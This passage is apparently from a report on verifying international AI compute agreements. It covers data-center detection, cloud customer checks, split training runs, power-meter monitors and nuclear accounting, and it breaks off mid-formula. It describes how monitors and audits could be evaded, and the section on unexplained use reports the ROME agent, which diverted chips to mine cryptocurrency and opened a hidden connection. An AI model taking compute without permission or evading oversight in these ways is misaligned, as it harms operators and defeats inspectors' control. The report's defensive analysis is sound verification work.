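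The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single piece of work, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. They don't report how many larger sites the sample included.

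Four misses are too few to show where detection fails. A program that could recognize half of all small data centers would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could be anywhere in that range, or lower with a better program. Intelligence agencies, with sharper images and other sources of information, may well do better.

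Koopmanschap and Barten also don't say how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, inspectors searching a country with a million candidate buildings would have a thousand false leads to check. This may explain why the Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful. Clymer's result suggests that a program can recognize a large data center in an image, but finding one in a large country is harder. Baker and colleagues therefore expect satellite and infrared images to help most when inspectors can visit the suspicious sites. They also suggest asking the companies that supply data centers' specialized equipment what they have sold and to whom.

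### Sites that someone is trying to hide

All these limits assume that nobody is hiding the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if someone is, nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult. A site with 100,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

The simplest way for a government to hide a data center might be to install the chips at an existing industrial site and use the cooling equipment already there. A cooling tower that would look odd beside a small hall looks normal at a large factory or university hospital.

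A hidden data center could also avoid the electricity grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. Gas turbines would be easier to get than a reactor, but they need a fuel supply and produce very hot exhaust. Private generation is also becoming less suspicious, because American policy has begun to encourage data centers to supply their own power.

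Putting a data center underground would hide the building, but its heat would still have to come out somewhere. Nearby instruments might detect vibrations from the cooling equipment, but they would be useful mainly for checking sites that inspectors already suspected. Dampers could hide these vibrations, and the instruments might not be able to distinguish a data center from other underground construction. Intercepting communications would probably not help much either, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and the operator can cut outside connections.

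Several methods that are weak alone may work well together. A building that looks ordinary may have an unusual electricity bill, and one with its own power plant may have conspicuous cooling. Someone who works at a hidden data center may also reveal it. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend whistleblower programs for this reason, but they stress that concealment has received little study. Their upper limit of 100,000 is a judgment that no experiment has tested.

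### Other buildings that use as much power

Even a perfect list of large, steady electricity users would not be a list of AI data centers. Cryptocurrency mines, where thousands of specialized computers compete to solve puzzles for payment, are the closest match. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 of them. The agency found figures for the maximum power use of 101, which together came to 10,275 megawatts, or about 100 megawatts each. (Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this total to all 137.)

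Heavy, constant power use doesn't prove that a site is a data center, because aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. In Rockdale, Texas, two of the largest Bitcoin mines, each able to use up to 500 megawatts, stand on the site of a former smelter. Infrared images have the same weakness. DataCentreNews UK reported that SatVu plans to use its satellite to monitor steel and cement works, which also give off heat.

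Combining methods makes some of these sites easy to rule out, since a photograph will usually distinguish a smelter from a data center. A cryptocurrency mine is harder to rule out, but many miners shut down when electricity is expensive, which the operator of a costly AI cluster would be reluctant to do. Mines therefore have less need for backup generators, and their power use should show more interruptions. A covert project could copy this behavior, but it would lose some computing time. Ordinary data centers are the hardest to rule out, because a building full of web servers, or a lawful classified data center, needs the same kinds of equipment as a building full of AI chips.

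A government may not know which of its electricity customers run large computing sites. The US Energy Information Administration said it was difficult to identify cryptocurrency miners among millions of users, and it planned a mandatory survey but later discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (April 2026) still relied on the agency's count from January 2024, which gave both location and capacity for only 52 mines. If American officials can't readily list the large computing sites in their own country, foreign inspectors who relied on power records would start with a long list of sites to explain.

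### More computing from the same power

Satellites and meters detect heat and electricity, so whether they can find a site depends on how much power it draws. Sites that draw the same power can have very different computing capacity, because some chips do far more work per watt. Two sites that Epoch AI follows illustrate this. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Google Omaha*, and the last column applies each site's ratio of computing capacity to power to a 10-megawatt facility.

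| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for the computers | H100-equivalents on 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 81,000 | 170 megawatts | about 4,800 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 199,000 | 237 megawatts | about 8,400 |
| Google Omaha, projected for the third quarter of 2028 | 904,000 | 395 megawatts | about 22,900 |

The projection for Omaha includes older chips. If Google keeps its present chips and adds new ones to reach the projected total, the new chips will provide about 4,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, more than nine times the ratio at Huawei's site. A hidden cluster of Huawei chips would be much easier to find than an equally powerful cluster of Google's newest chips because it would use far more power.

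According to Scher and Thiergart, chips' performance per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents with one year's chips could hold 16,000 with the next year's and more than 100,000 after five years. To keep finding every cluster of 10,000, an inspectorate would have to lower its power threshold over those five years from 10 megawatts to about 1 megawatt, a scale at which data centers use the same chillers as hospitals.

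Koopmanschap and Barten state their limits in H100-equivalents, but their evidence is about power use in megawatts. Their figure of 10,000 is about right for H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The same evidence implies a limit several times higher for a site filled with the newest chips, which do more computing per megawatt.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

A dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how well heat images work as evidence. In June 2024 xAI announced that it would build a very large data center there, later called Colossus 1, and soon began installing gas turbines to power it. In January 2025 it applied for a permit to run 15 turbines. That April, aerial photographs commissioned by an environmental group that opposed the turbines showed 35, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*.

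The city's mayor, Paul Young, who supported the project and had been in contact with the company, said, "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on." He said the other turbines were in storage on the site. Later in April, the law center sent an aircraft back with an infrared camera. Kerr (2025), in *Elon Musk's xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*, reported that the new images showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat. Neither xAI nor Young responded to Kerr's request for comment.

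The images are strong evidence that far more than 15 turbines were running when the aircraft passed over. A turbine stays hot for a while after it shuts down, so slightly fewer than 33 may have been running, but leftover heat is unlikely to explain all 18 extra turbines. The images can't show how many were running on the day Young spoke, up to two weeks earlier, or how many hours each one usually ran. Kerr wrote that all 33 were "likely in use" at the time. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reported that the heat suggested they were operating. The law center goes further in its timeline and calls the mayor's claim false.

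Images could not show whether xAI was allowed to run the turbines. In August 2024, the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported that they needed no permit. Willison (2025) quotes a webinar speaker's argument for this, that the rules let temporary sources of pollution stay for up to 364 days. County officials took a similar view, and in December 2025 the local air pollution board dismissed the law center's appeal as moot. But in January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable turbines require permits.

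Images also helped establish when xAI removed the extra turbines. The law center's timeline says this happened after the center threatened to sue in June 2025, but the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* says it happened only after the county granted a permit for 15 turbines on July 2. According to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, an infrared image from July 1 showed 24 still there. A satellite photograph from October shows 12. The company had evidently removed some before it got the permit and others afterward.

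Finding a covert data center would be much harder. xAI had announced where it was building, local residents had reported the turbines, and the law center could legally fly over them. Turbine exhaust is also hundreds of degrees hotter than the surrounding air, while the air from a data center's chillers is only somewhat warmer. Electricity records would have understated the site's power use, because the 150 megawatts that the local utility said it was supplying to xAI in May 2025 did not include power from the turbines.

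## What can cloud providers' customer records reveal?

A covert project can rent chips in someone else's data center instead of building its own. Outside observers would see nothing unusual, because the data center is already known and its heat and power use have an ordinary explanation. The cloud provider's records, however, show who rented the chips and for how long. These records make it easy to spot a customer who rents enough chips for a large training run under one name, but much harder to spot one who uses several names. They don't cover developers that own their chips.

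### From banks to cloud companies

Governments first required know-your-customer checks of banks, to fight money laundering and terrorist financing. An American bank has to verify who a customer is, find out who really owns a company that wants an account, and judge how risky the customer is. It then monitors the account and reports suspicious activity to a unit of the Treasury. It must also report transactions above $10,000 in a day.

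*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out AI chips check their customers and report risky ones. When a customer approached a set amount of compute, the provider would collect the company's registration papers, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. The customer would state what the compute was for, and the provider would record how much the customer used. Above the threshold, the provider would report customers who fit the government's description of high risk, such as a company with unclear funding or one that asks for far more compute than the leading models need. The government could then order the provider to cut the customer off, which isn't possible with chips the customer has already bought.

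In their now historical proposal, Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023, and expected governments to revise it regularly. The United States has since adopted parts of the proposal, mainly to keep Chinese companies away from American chips.

American regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports increased sharply, but so did customers' attempts to avoid them. Compliance cost an estimated $274 billion worldwide in 2022, but Egan and Heim expected a compute scheme to cost much less because it would cover so few customers.

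### What a provider can see

Seferis and Fist (2026) point out in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data. The table combines their list with Egan and Heim's.

| Information | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, billing address, payment details and internet addresses | Yes |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing |
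| Connections between chips, network traffic and energy use | Yes, for running the equipment |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do |
| Code, training data and model settings | No |
| Purpose | Only what the customer states |

Billing records are enough to estimate the largest training run a customer could have done. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2.9 million H100 chip-days, which would appear on the bill as roughly 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Egan and Heim note that customers usually negotiate orders this large with a sales team and have to reserve thousands of connected chips in advance, so the provider should know about the customer before the run starts. Egan and Heim also suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, in case a customer starts small and keeps adding chips.

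A customer's total compute use is only a rough guide to how much went into any one model, because developers run many experiments before and alongside the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that a whole project may use two to four times as much compute as the final run. A customer whose total reaches 10^26 FLOP may therefore have used only a quarter to a half of that on the final run.

A large training run would typically appear in the records as thousands of identical chips, reserved as one block and connected by very fast links. The chips would run day and night for weeks and exchange little data with the internet. A chatbot service also needs many chips, but it constantly exchanges data with its users. These differences justify asking the customer about the workload, but they don't prove what the chips are doing. Some providers sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware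 prevents even the provider from seeing a customer's data. Telling training from inference more reliably requires measurements inside the data center.

### One run divided among many accounts

Some bank customers try to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule by dividing a large sum into smaller transactions. This is called structuring, and it is now a crime in itself. AI developers could do something similar with a training run, and Seferis and Fist describe three ways:

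- The developer trains the model for a while under one account, saves it, and continues under another.
- Several accounts train copies of the model at the same time and periodically combine what the copies have learned.
- The developer disguises the work, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that training looks like a chatbot service.

Their detection method uses only the kinds of records in the table. It starts by checking each job's total compute, its speed, and the capacity of the links between its machines. The method classifies a job as training if it exceeds the limits for all three measures, and as potential training if it exceeds any of them. Where the law requires reports above 10^26 FLOP, they suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP for this step, equivalent to running 1,000 H100s for a month, because many small jobs may belong to one large run.

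The method then adds up the compute used by a customer's suspicious jobs, including jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. Inspectors would look into the customer if the total exceeded the legal threshold, or if the jobs' combined speed was high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. Seferis and Fist consider anything slower safe enough, since the rest of the field would have advanced beyond the model by the time it was finished.

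Seferis and Fist argue that this method is hard to evade because developers can add activity to disguise training but can't reduce the compute it needs. Copies trained in parallel also have to exchange updates about as large as the model itself. Researchers have found ways to cut this traffic about 500-fold, but the experiments that Seferis and Fist cited, from 2023 and 2024, used only 32 chips and models of up to a billion parameters. Even after such a cut, they expect the traffic of a frontier training run to be large and regular enough to notice. They accept that the method would fail if developers could train the parts of a model almost independently and join them at the end. Developers have since trained larger models with little communication, so this exception deserves more weight than Seferis and Fist gave it.

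Seferis and Fist worked through the ways a developer might cheat and argued that the method would detect each one, apart from that exception. They concluded that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement," but they did not test the method on real or simulated cloud records.

That seems right for a customer who uses one identity, but the calculation adds up jobs for each customer separately, so it depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same customer. Shell companies would gain little by taking turns, because each would need the full cluster during its turn and could be detected by its computing speed. They would gain much more by working in parallel. Ten shell companies with 800 H100s each could together complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a year, while each stayed well below the limits on total compute and speed. The regular traffic between them would be a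 clue, but only to someone who could compare the network records of ten apparently unrelated customers.

The method would also flag many innocent customers. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the speed limit is equivalent to roughly 2,000 to 2,600 H100s, and many companies that only run chatbots use more than that. Seferis and Fist think the method is worth using despite unnecessary inspections, partly because they assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run. But dozens of smaller cloud companies also rent out AI chips, and a training run split among providers needs only a fraction of its chips from each.

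### The American rules

The United States came closest to a general scheme in January 2024, when the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed one in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify their customers' identities and, according to the law firm Blank Rome, report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department would have learned about foreign developers using American clouds, but not about American developers.

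Critics doubted that identity checks on cloud customers would stop capable attackers. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that stayed hidden for a long time partly by using valid accounts. The proposed Commerce Department rule requiring these checks rested partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025, and the department does not appear to have completed it since.

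Another attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), cloud companies would have had to ask in some cases whether a customer planned to export the model it was training.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a 2009 official opinion that cloud computing was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, largely closes that gap. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center now needs a license if they know it will provide "significant"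 computing power to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

The threshold for "significant" is fairly low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. These would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. They draw only about one megawatt, so ownership checks could expose customers that satellites would miss.

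The American government should learn from license applications which Chinese companies want to rent large numbers of advanced chips, and where. The applications won't show how the companies use the chips, and other governments have no right to see the applications. The limit applies to one data center or to several that are linked and run as a whole, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without reaching it. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, so a customer might falsely claim to be running one. Data centers that already rented large numbers of chips to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, so it is too early to judge how many will comply.

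### The European notification duty

The European Union requires notices from developers, not cloud providers. Under Articles 51 and 52 of its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after it becomes clear that it will. Ten thousand H100s take about a month to reach that amount, so an honest developer will usually know well in advance. The duty has applied since August 2025. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

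These notices to the Commission cover models intended for the European market. A company that trains a model only for its own internal research may not have to notify the Commission, and the Act excludes AI for military, defense and national security purposes. A covert developer would not notify it at all. The notices still help form a baseline, because they show which large training runs developers have declared. If a provider's records showed that a customer had used 70 million chip-hours and the Commission had received no notice, that would be a compute anomaly, though the customer might be running a chatbot service. But the Act gives the Commission no routine access to cloud companies' customer records, so nobody makes this comparison.

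### Owned chips, foreign providers and false names

The largest gap in these records is compute use by developers that own their chips. Several of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity train their own models. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies could keep the same records about their internal projects. This would be worthwhile, but each company would be reporting on itself, so an inspector would need another way to check its records.

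A customer could also go to a provider in a country with looser rules. To address this, Egan and Heim propose an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering, backed by the threat of withholding American chips from countries that refuse to cooperate. The November rule shows that the United States can use access to its chips to influence foreign data centers that want them. It has much less influence over a Chinese data center that uses Huawei chips. Even good records might not reassure a rival government, since Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American company's word that none of its customers was a secret American project.

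Shell companies can hide a customer's real owner. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to report their owners, which took effect in January 2024, would make this harder, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Their other suggestion, spot checks by government investigators, is more promising. So few customers rent thousands of chips that investigators could look at each one, and a cloud bill of $100 million or more would be hard to explain for a company with no staff or products.

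Identity checks might also stop an AI system from opening an account for itself. For this reason, Egan and Heim suggest that providers verify that every customer is a real legal entity. The check would not help if the system used stolen credentials, because the account's owner would already have passed it. A sudden jump in use might still alert the provider or the owner who received the bill.

Privacy is a weaker objection, at least to recording each customer's total chip-hours. Providers already count chip-hours to bill customers, and they can add them up without reading anyone's code or data. The objection becomes serious when inspectors want to know what the chips were doing, because customers have good commercial reasons to keep that secret.

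A training run divided among providers will show up only if someone can combine their records, and competition law may restrict what rival companies can tell one another. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) suggests a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. The technique works only if the customer gave both companies the same identity.

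They also recommend that cloud companies report to the Commerce Department every six months how much compute they have rented to each region, including rentals below the threshold. The companies would then not need to share data with one another. A sharp rise in small rentals from one country might mean that a developer there was splitting up a large training run, or that companies there were renting chips abroad for routine work to free their own for training.

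## Can unexplained use be detected inside a data center that is already known?

A company that owns its chips has no cloud provider recording how much computing it does. To look for undeclared work in its data centers, inspectors would have to compare each site's computing capacity with the work the company declared. Researchers made quick progress on this in 2026, mostly in small experiments. However, a tenth of a 100,000-chip site is enough for a major training run, and nobody has shown that inspectors could reliably rule out undeclared use of that size.

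### Adding up the declared work

Compute accounting starts from the most work a site could have done and subtracts whatever the operator can explain:

unexplained work = chips × time − declared jobs − idle time

A site with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days in a year. If its operator declares jobs that took up 90% of them, 3.65 million chip-days are left undeclared, as many as 10,000 chips provide in a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2.9 million chip-days, so the undeclared tenth would be enough for one.

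Some of that tenth must be idle time, because chips break, operators keep spares, and new racks sit unused until their first job. If 7% of the site's chip-days were idle, the unexplained remainder would shrink to 1.1 million chip-days, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little for the run. The result therefore depends heavily on the idle share, which only the operator can easily measure.

Chip-days also don't show how hard each chip was working. A job that occupied 1,000 chips for ten days might have needed only eight days, so inspectors need their own estimate of how long each declared job should take. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors re-run samples of the declared work on a separate, physically secured cluster and use power meters to check the declared total. This would also help to expose false declarations. But they say researchers still have to work out how to estimate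 how efficiently a given job should run and how much power it should draw.

### What a power meter can rule out

A power meter is attractive because it can sit outside the chips, where the operator's software can't change its readings. Every operation uses some energy, so the energy a site consumes puts some limit on how much computing it did:

energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead

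The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the numbers it is multiplying, the format in which it stores them, and its voltage. The operator controls all three, so two sites can draw exactly the same power while doing very different amounts of computation.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing this uncertainty could conceal. In terms of energy alone, their limit is:

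largest hidden work = (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

More declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it uses, which leaves more room to hide undeclared work. It also leaves less free time on the chips, so the researchers calculated a second limit from that free time and used the lower of the two.

They then measured these quantities on Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's stated capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. It is deliberately cautious because it assumes that every unknown takes the value most helpful to a cheater, which may not be possible with any real schedule. But a schedule they designed to use the same energy as honest work hid work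 equal to at least 41% of stated capacity.

When inspectors can also re-run the declared work and observe the conditions in which the chips operate, the limit falls as low as 5.9%. But if the figure for A100s holds for H100s, 5.9% of a year's peak capacity at a site with 100,000 H100s is about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice the size of the training run above. The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the operator did the work it declared, so power readings can support compute accounting but can't replace it.

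### Recognizing undeclared work on one chip

Power readings may be more useful for showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Earlier researchers gave a program labeled examples of training and other work, and it learned to tell them apart with 97% or 98% accuracy. It did much worse on training disguised in a way the examples didn't include, and in one case it recognized only 43% of that training.

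Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a program that learned only what declared work looks like and flagged everything else. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The prohibited work was training, both undisguised and hidden in five ways.

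The program divided the recordings into five-second windows and scored each by how much it differed from the declared work. Kimpson used a second recording of declared work to set the threshold, so that about 5% of that recording's windows would exceed it. The program raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including the disguised kinds. Most of these windows came from recordings that Kimpson had used while developing the method. A stricter test used recordings from a separate day, in which short episodes of training were hidden within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It also raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

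These results are excellent, but the test was small. The model ran on a single chip and had 168 million parameters, about one six-thousandth of the number in a one-trillion-parameter network. None of the disguises adapted to the detector, and Kimpson did not test the disguise that had caused earlier programs the most trouble.

The most serious weakness is that the recording of declared work has to come from the operator's own chips. If the recording leaves something out, inspectors will probably notice. A monitor whose recording included no idle time was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training as declared work. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work, so it appears to be working perfectly.

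Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, repeat it over several days, and test the monitor with training they run themselves. Repetition is needed even when the operator is honest, because a monitor that relied on a recording from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Testing with known training exposes some faulty monitors, but others detect ordinary training and still miss hidden training.

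### From one chip to 100,000

Kimpson's monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If each chip at a site of 100,000 had its own monitor with that false alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. To reduce this to one a day, each monitor would have to average 274 years between false alarms.

The true false-alarm rate could be much higher or lower than one in 8.8 hours. The chip ran inference for only 28 minutes of that time, and the single alarm came while it was idle. Because there were no alarms during those 28 minutes, Kimpson could conclude only that the rate during inference was probably below 6.3 an hour. At that upper limit, the whole site would produce 630,000 false alarms an hour.

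Inspectors would not have to investigate every alarm. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while random false alarms are short and scattered. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 30 of the 100,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment. If 10,000 chips were in alarm for an hour, there would have to be another explanation.

That reasoning works only if the false alarms are independent, and they probably wouldn't be. When an operator updates its software or introduces a new model, the current is likely to change on thousands of chips at once. Operators would have to announce such changes so that inspectors could record the new work. This could be burdensome at a site that serves many models, and Kimpson did not test how the burden grows with the number of declared jobs.

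A real alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the chip did ordinary computing unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent cause. The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends that both sides identify common false alarms in advance and agree on an investigation that can trace each alarm to either a technical fault or malice.

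A meter for the whole building would avoid the need for 100,000 sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a method that uses one, but its tests used simulated power records, so the method's false-alarm rate holds only if real data centers resemble the simulation. The method also doesn't show how large a training run is, so it could not distinguish a forbidden run from a small one that the rules allow.

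### Publishing how a company divides its compute

Besides using sensors, outside auditors could check the records that companies already keep of the jobs on their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers. Auditors would have to check both that the compute they can see was used as reported and that the company has no other compute they can't see. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development needs both checks, even one that doesn't mention compute, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody is monitoring.

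A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how this could work. A company would log every job, with the type of chip, the hours used and who started it. It would sort the jobs into those that help make AI more capable and those that don't, estimate its idle time, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An auditor would then check the totals. In an example without any slowdown, 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% sits idle.

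The report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If a tenth of that compute were misclassified, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. The sample helps only if the descriptions are honest, so Dean and Larsen want legal penalties for misreporting. They worry most about misclassified research and compute outside the company's records, partly because both can occur without anyone deliberately lying.

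Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic scheme, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That figure is an estimate, and no auditor has yet tried the scheme on a real company. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

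In the table, the error is assumed to be a share of a company's total compute, so how much compute 6% represents depends on the company's size.

| Company's total, in H100-equivalents | 6% of the total | Time for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 16 months |
| 1 million | 60,000 | 48 days |
| 5 million | 300,000 | 10 days |

The last row roughly matches the computing capacity Google owned at the end of 2025, though Google rents many of its chips to others. A company with one million H100-equivalents could complete seven runs of this size in a year within the margin of error.

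Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to let companies prove that they are slowing down. An error of 6 percentage points is tolerable for that purpose. If a company says it has cut its capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, and the true figure is 26%, it has still slowed down a lot. But the same audit would be poor evidence that the company had no secret training run.

### When an AI system is the unexplained user

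An operator with a covert project wants to deceive the inspectors, but if an AI system takes chips without permission, the operator is the victim and has good reason to search its own records.

The best-documented case is ROME, the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency. Its developers' paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker.

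But the violations kept happening at irregular times, across several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted chips from its own training to mine cryptocurrency. In one instance it had also opened a hidden connection to a computer outside Alibaba.

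Nobody had asked the agent to do this, and its tasks did not require it. Oramas (2026) writes in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* that the agent had apparently worked out that more computing power and money would help with its tasks. The researchers don't go that far, and call the behavior a side effect of training an agent to use tools. The Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) also goes too far, because the researchers describe an outgoing connection, not a model that copied itself elsewhere.

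The researchers don't say how much compute the agent diverted, but ROME's own training can serve as a comparison. The model has 30 billion parameters, according to Oramas, and the team prepared about 130 billion tokens of code and agent data for it. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, one pass through that data would take at most about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 680 H100 chip-days. The true figure is lower because ROME uses only some of its parameters for each token. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs more than 4,000 times as much compute. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the trial-and-error stage of training, in which the mining took place.

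Compute accounting would almost certainly have missed a diversion on this scale. At a site with 100,000 chips, even 680 chip-days is about 0.002% of a year's capacity, far below any margin of error discussed here. The firewall caught the agent because mining software has to communicate with computers outside the data center. A system that used stolen chips only for calculations inside the building would not produce that traffic.

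Better logs might help investigators trace an unexpected job back to the AI agent responsible. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record which agent started each research job and which further jobs and agents that job started. But an agent that can start jobs may also be able to interfere with the software that logs them.

A sensor outside the chip would be harder for an AI system to tamper with. Kimpson assumed an opponent who controls all the software but can't touch the sensor, which fits a rogue AI system as well as a dishonest operator. However, ROME was on servers meant for training, while Kimpson's declared work included only inference and idle time. It is still unknown whether the method could detect mining, or a second training run, on chips that are supposed to be training.

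## How large must a discrepancy be before it means anything?

Every way of counting chips or computing work has some error, so gaps will appear even when nobody is hiding anything. Before treating a gap as a warning, inspectors need to know how large a gap ordinary errors could produce. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and their formula works for chips too. It suggests that a worldwide count is very unlikely to reveal a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, although a count at one site or of one shipment could reveal much smaller losses. Even then, most alarms will be false if the operators of nearly all the suspected sites are innocent.

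### Plutonium missing on paper

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, which is useful for both new fuel and bombs. About once a year the operator measures how much plutonium it has and compares the result with its records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the difference "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = starting stock + plutonium received − plutonium removed − ending stock

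If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900, it should have 600 left. If the operator finds only 570, 30 kilograms are unaccounted for.

That difference may mean nothing, because much of the plutonium is in liquids and powders that nobody can measure exactly. The standard error describes how large these errors usually are. If no plutonium is missing, the measured difference will be within one standard error of zero about two-thirds of the time.

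Suppose inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing. They should then raise an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. A real loss of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger, or 3.29 in all. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the resulting formula, which the IAEA once used to estimate what its accounting could detect:

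smallest loss detected 95% of the time = 3.29 × relative error × amount processed

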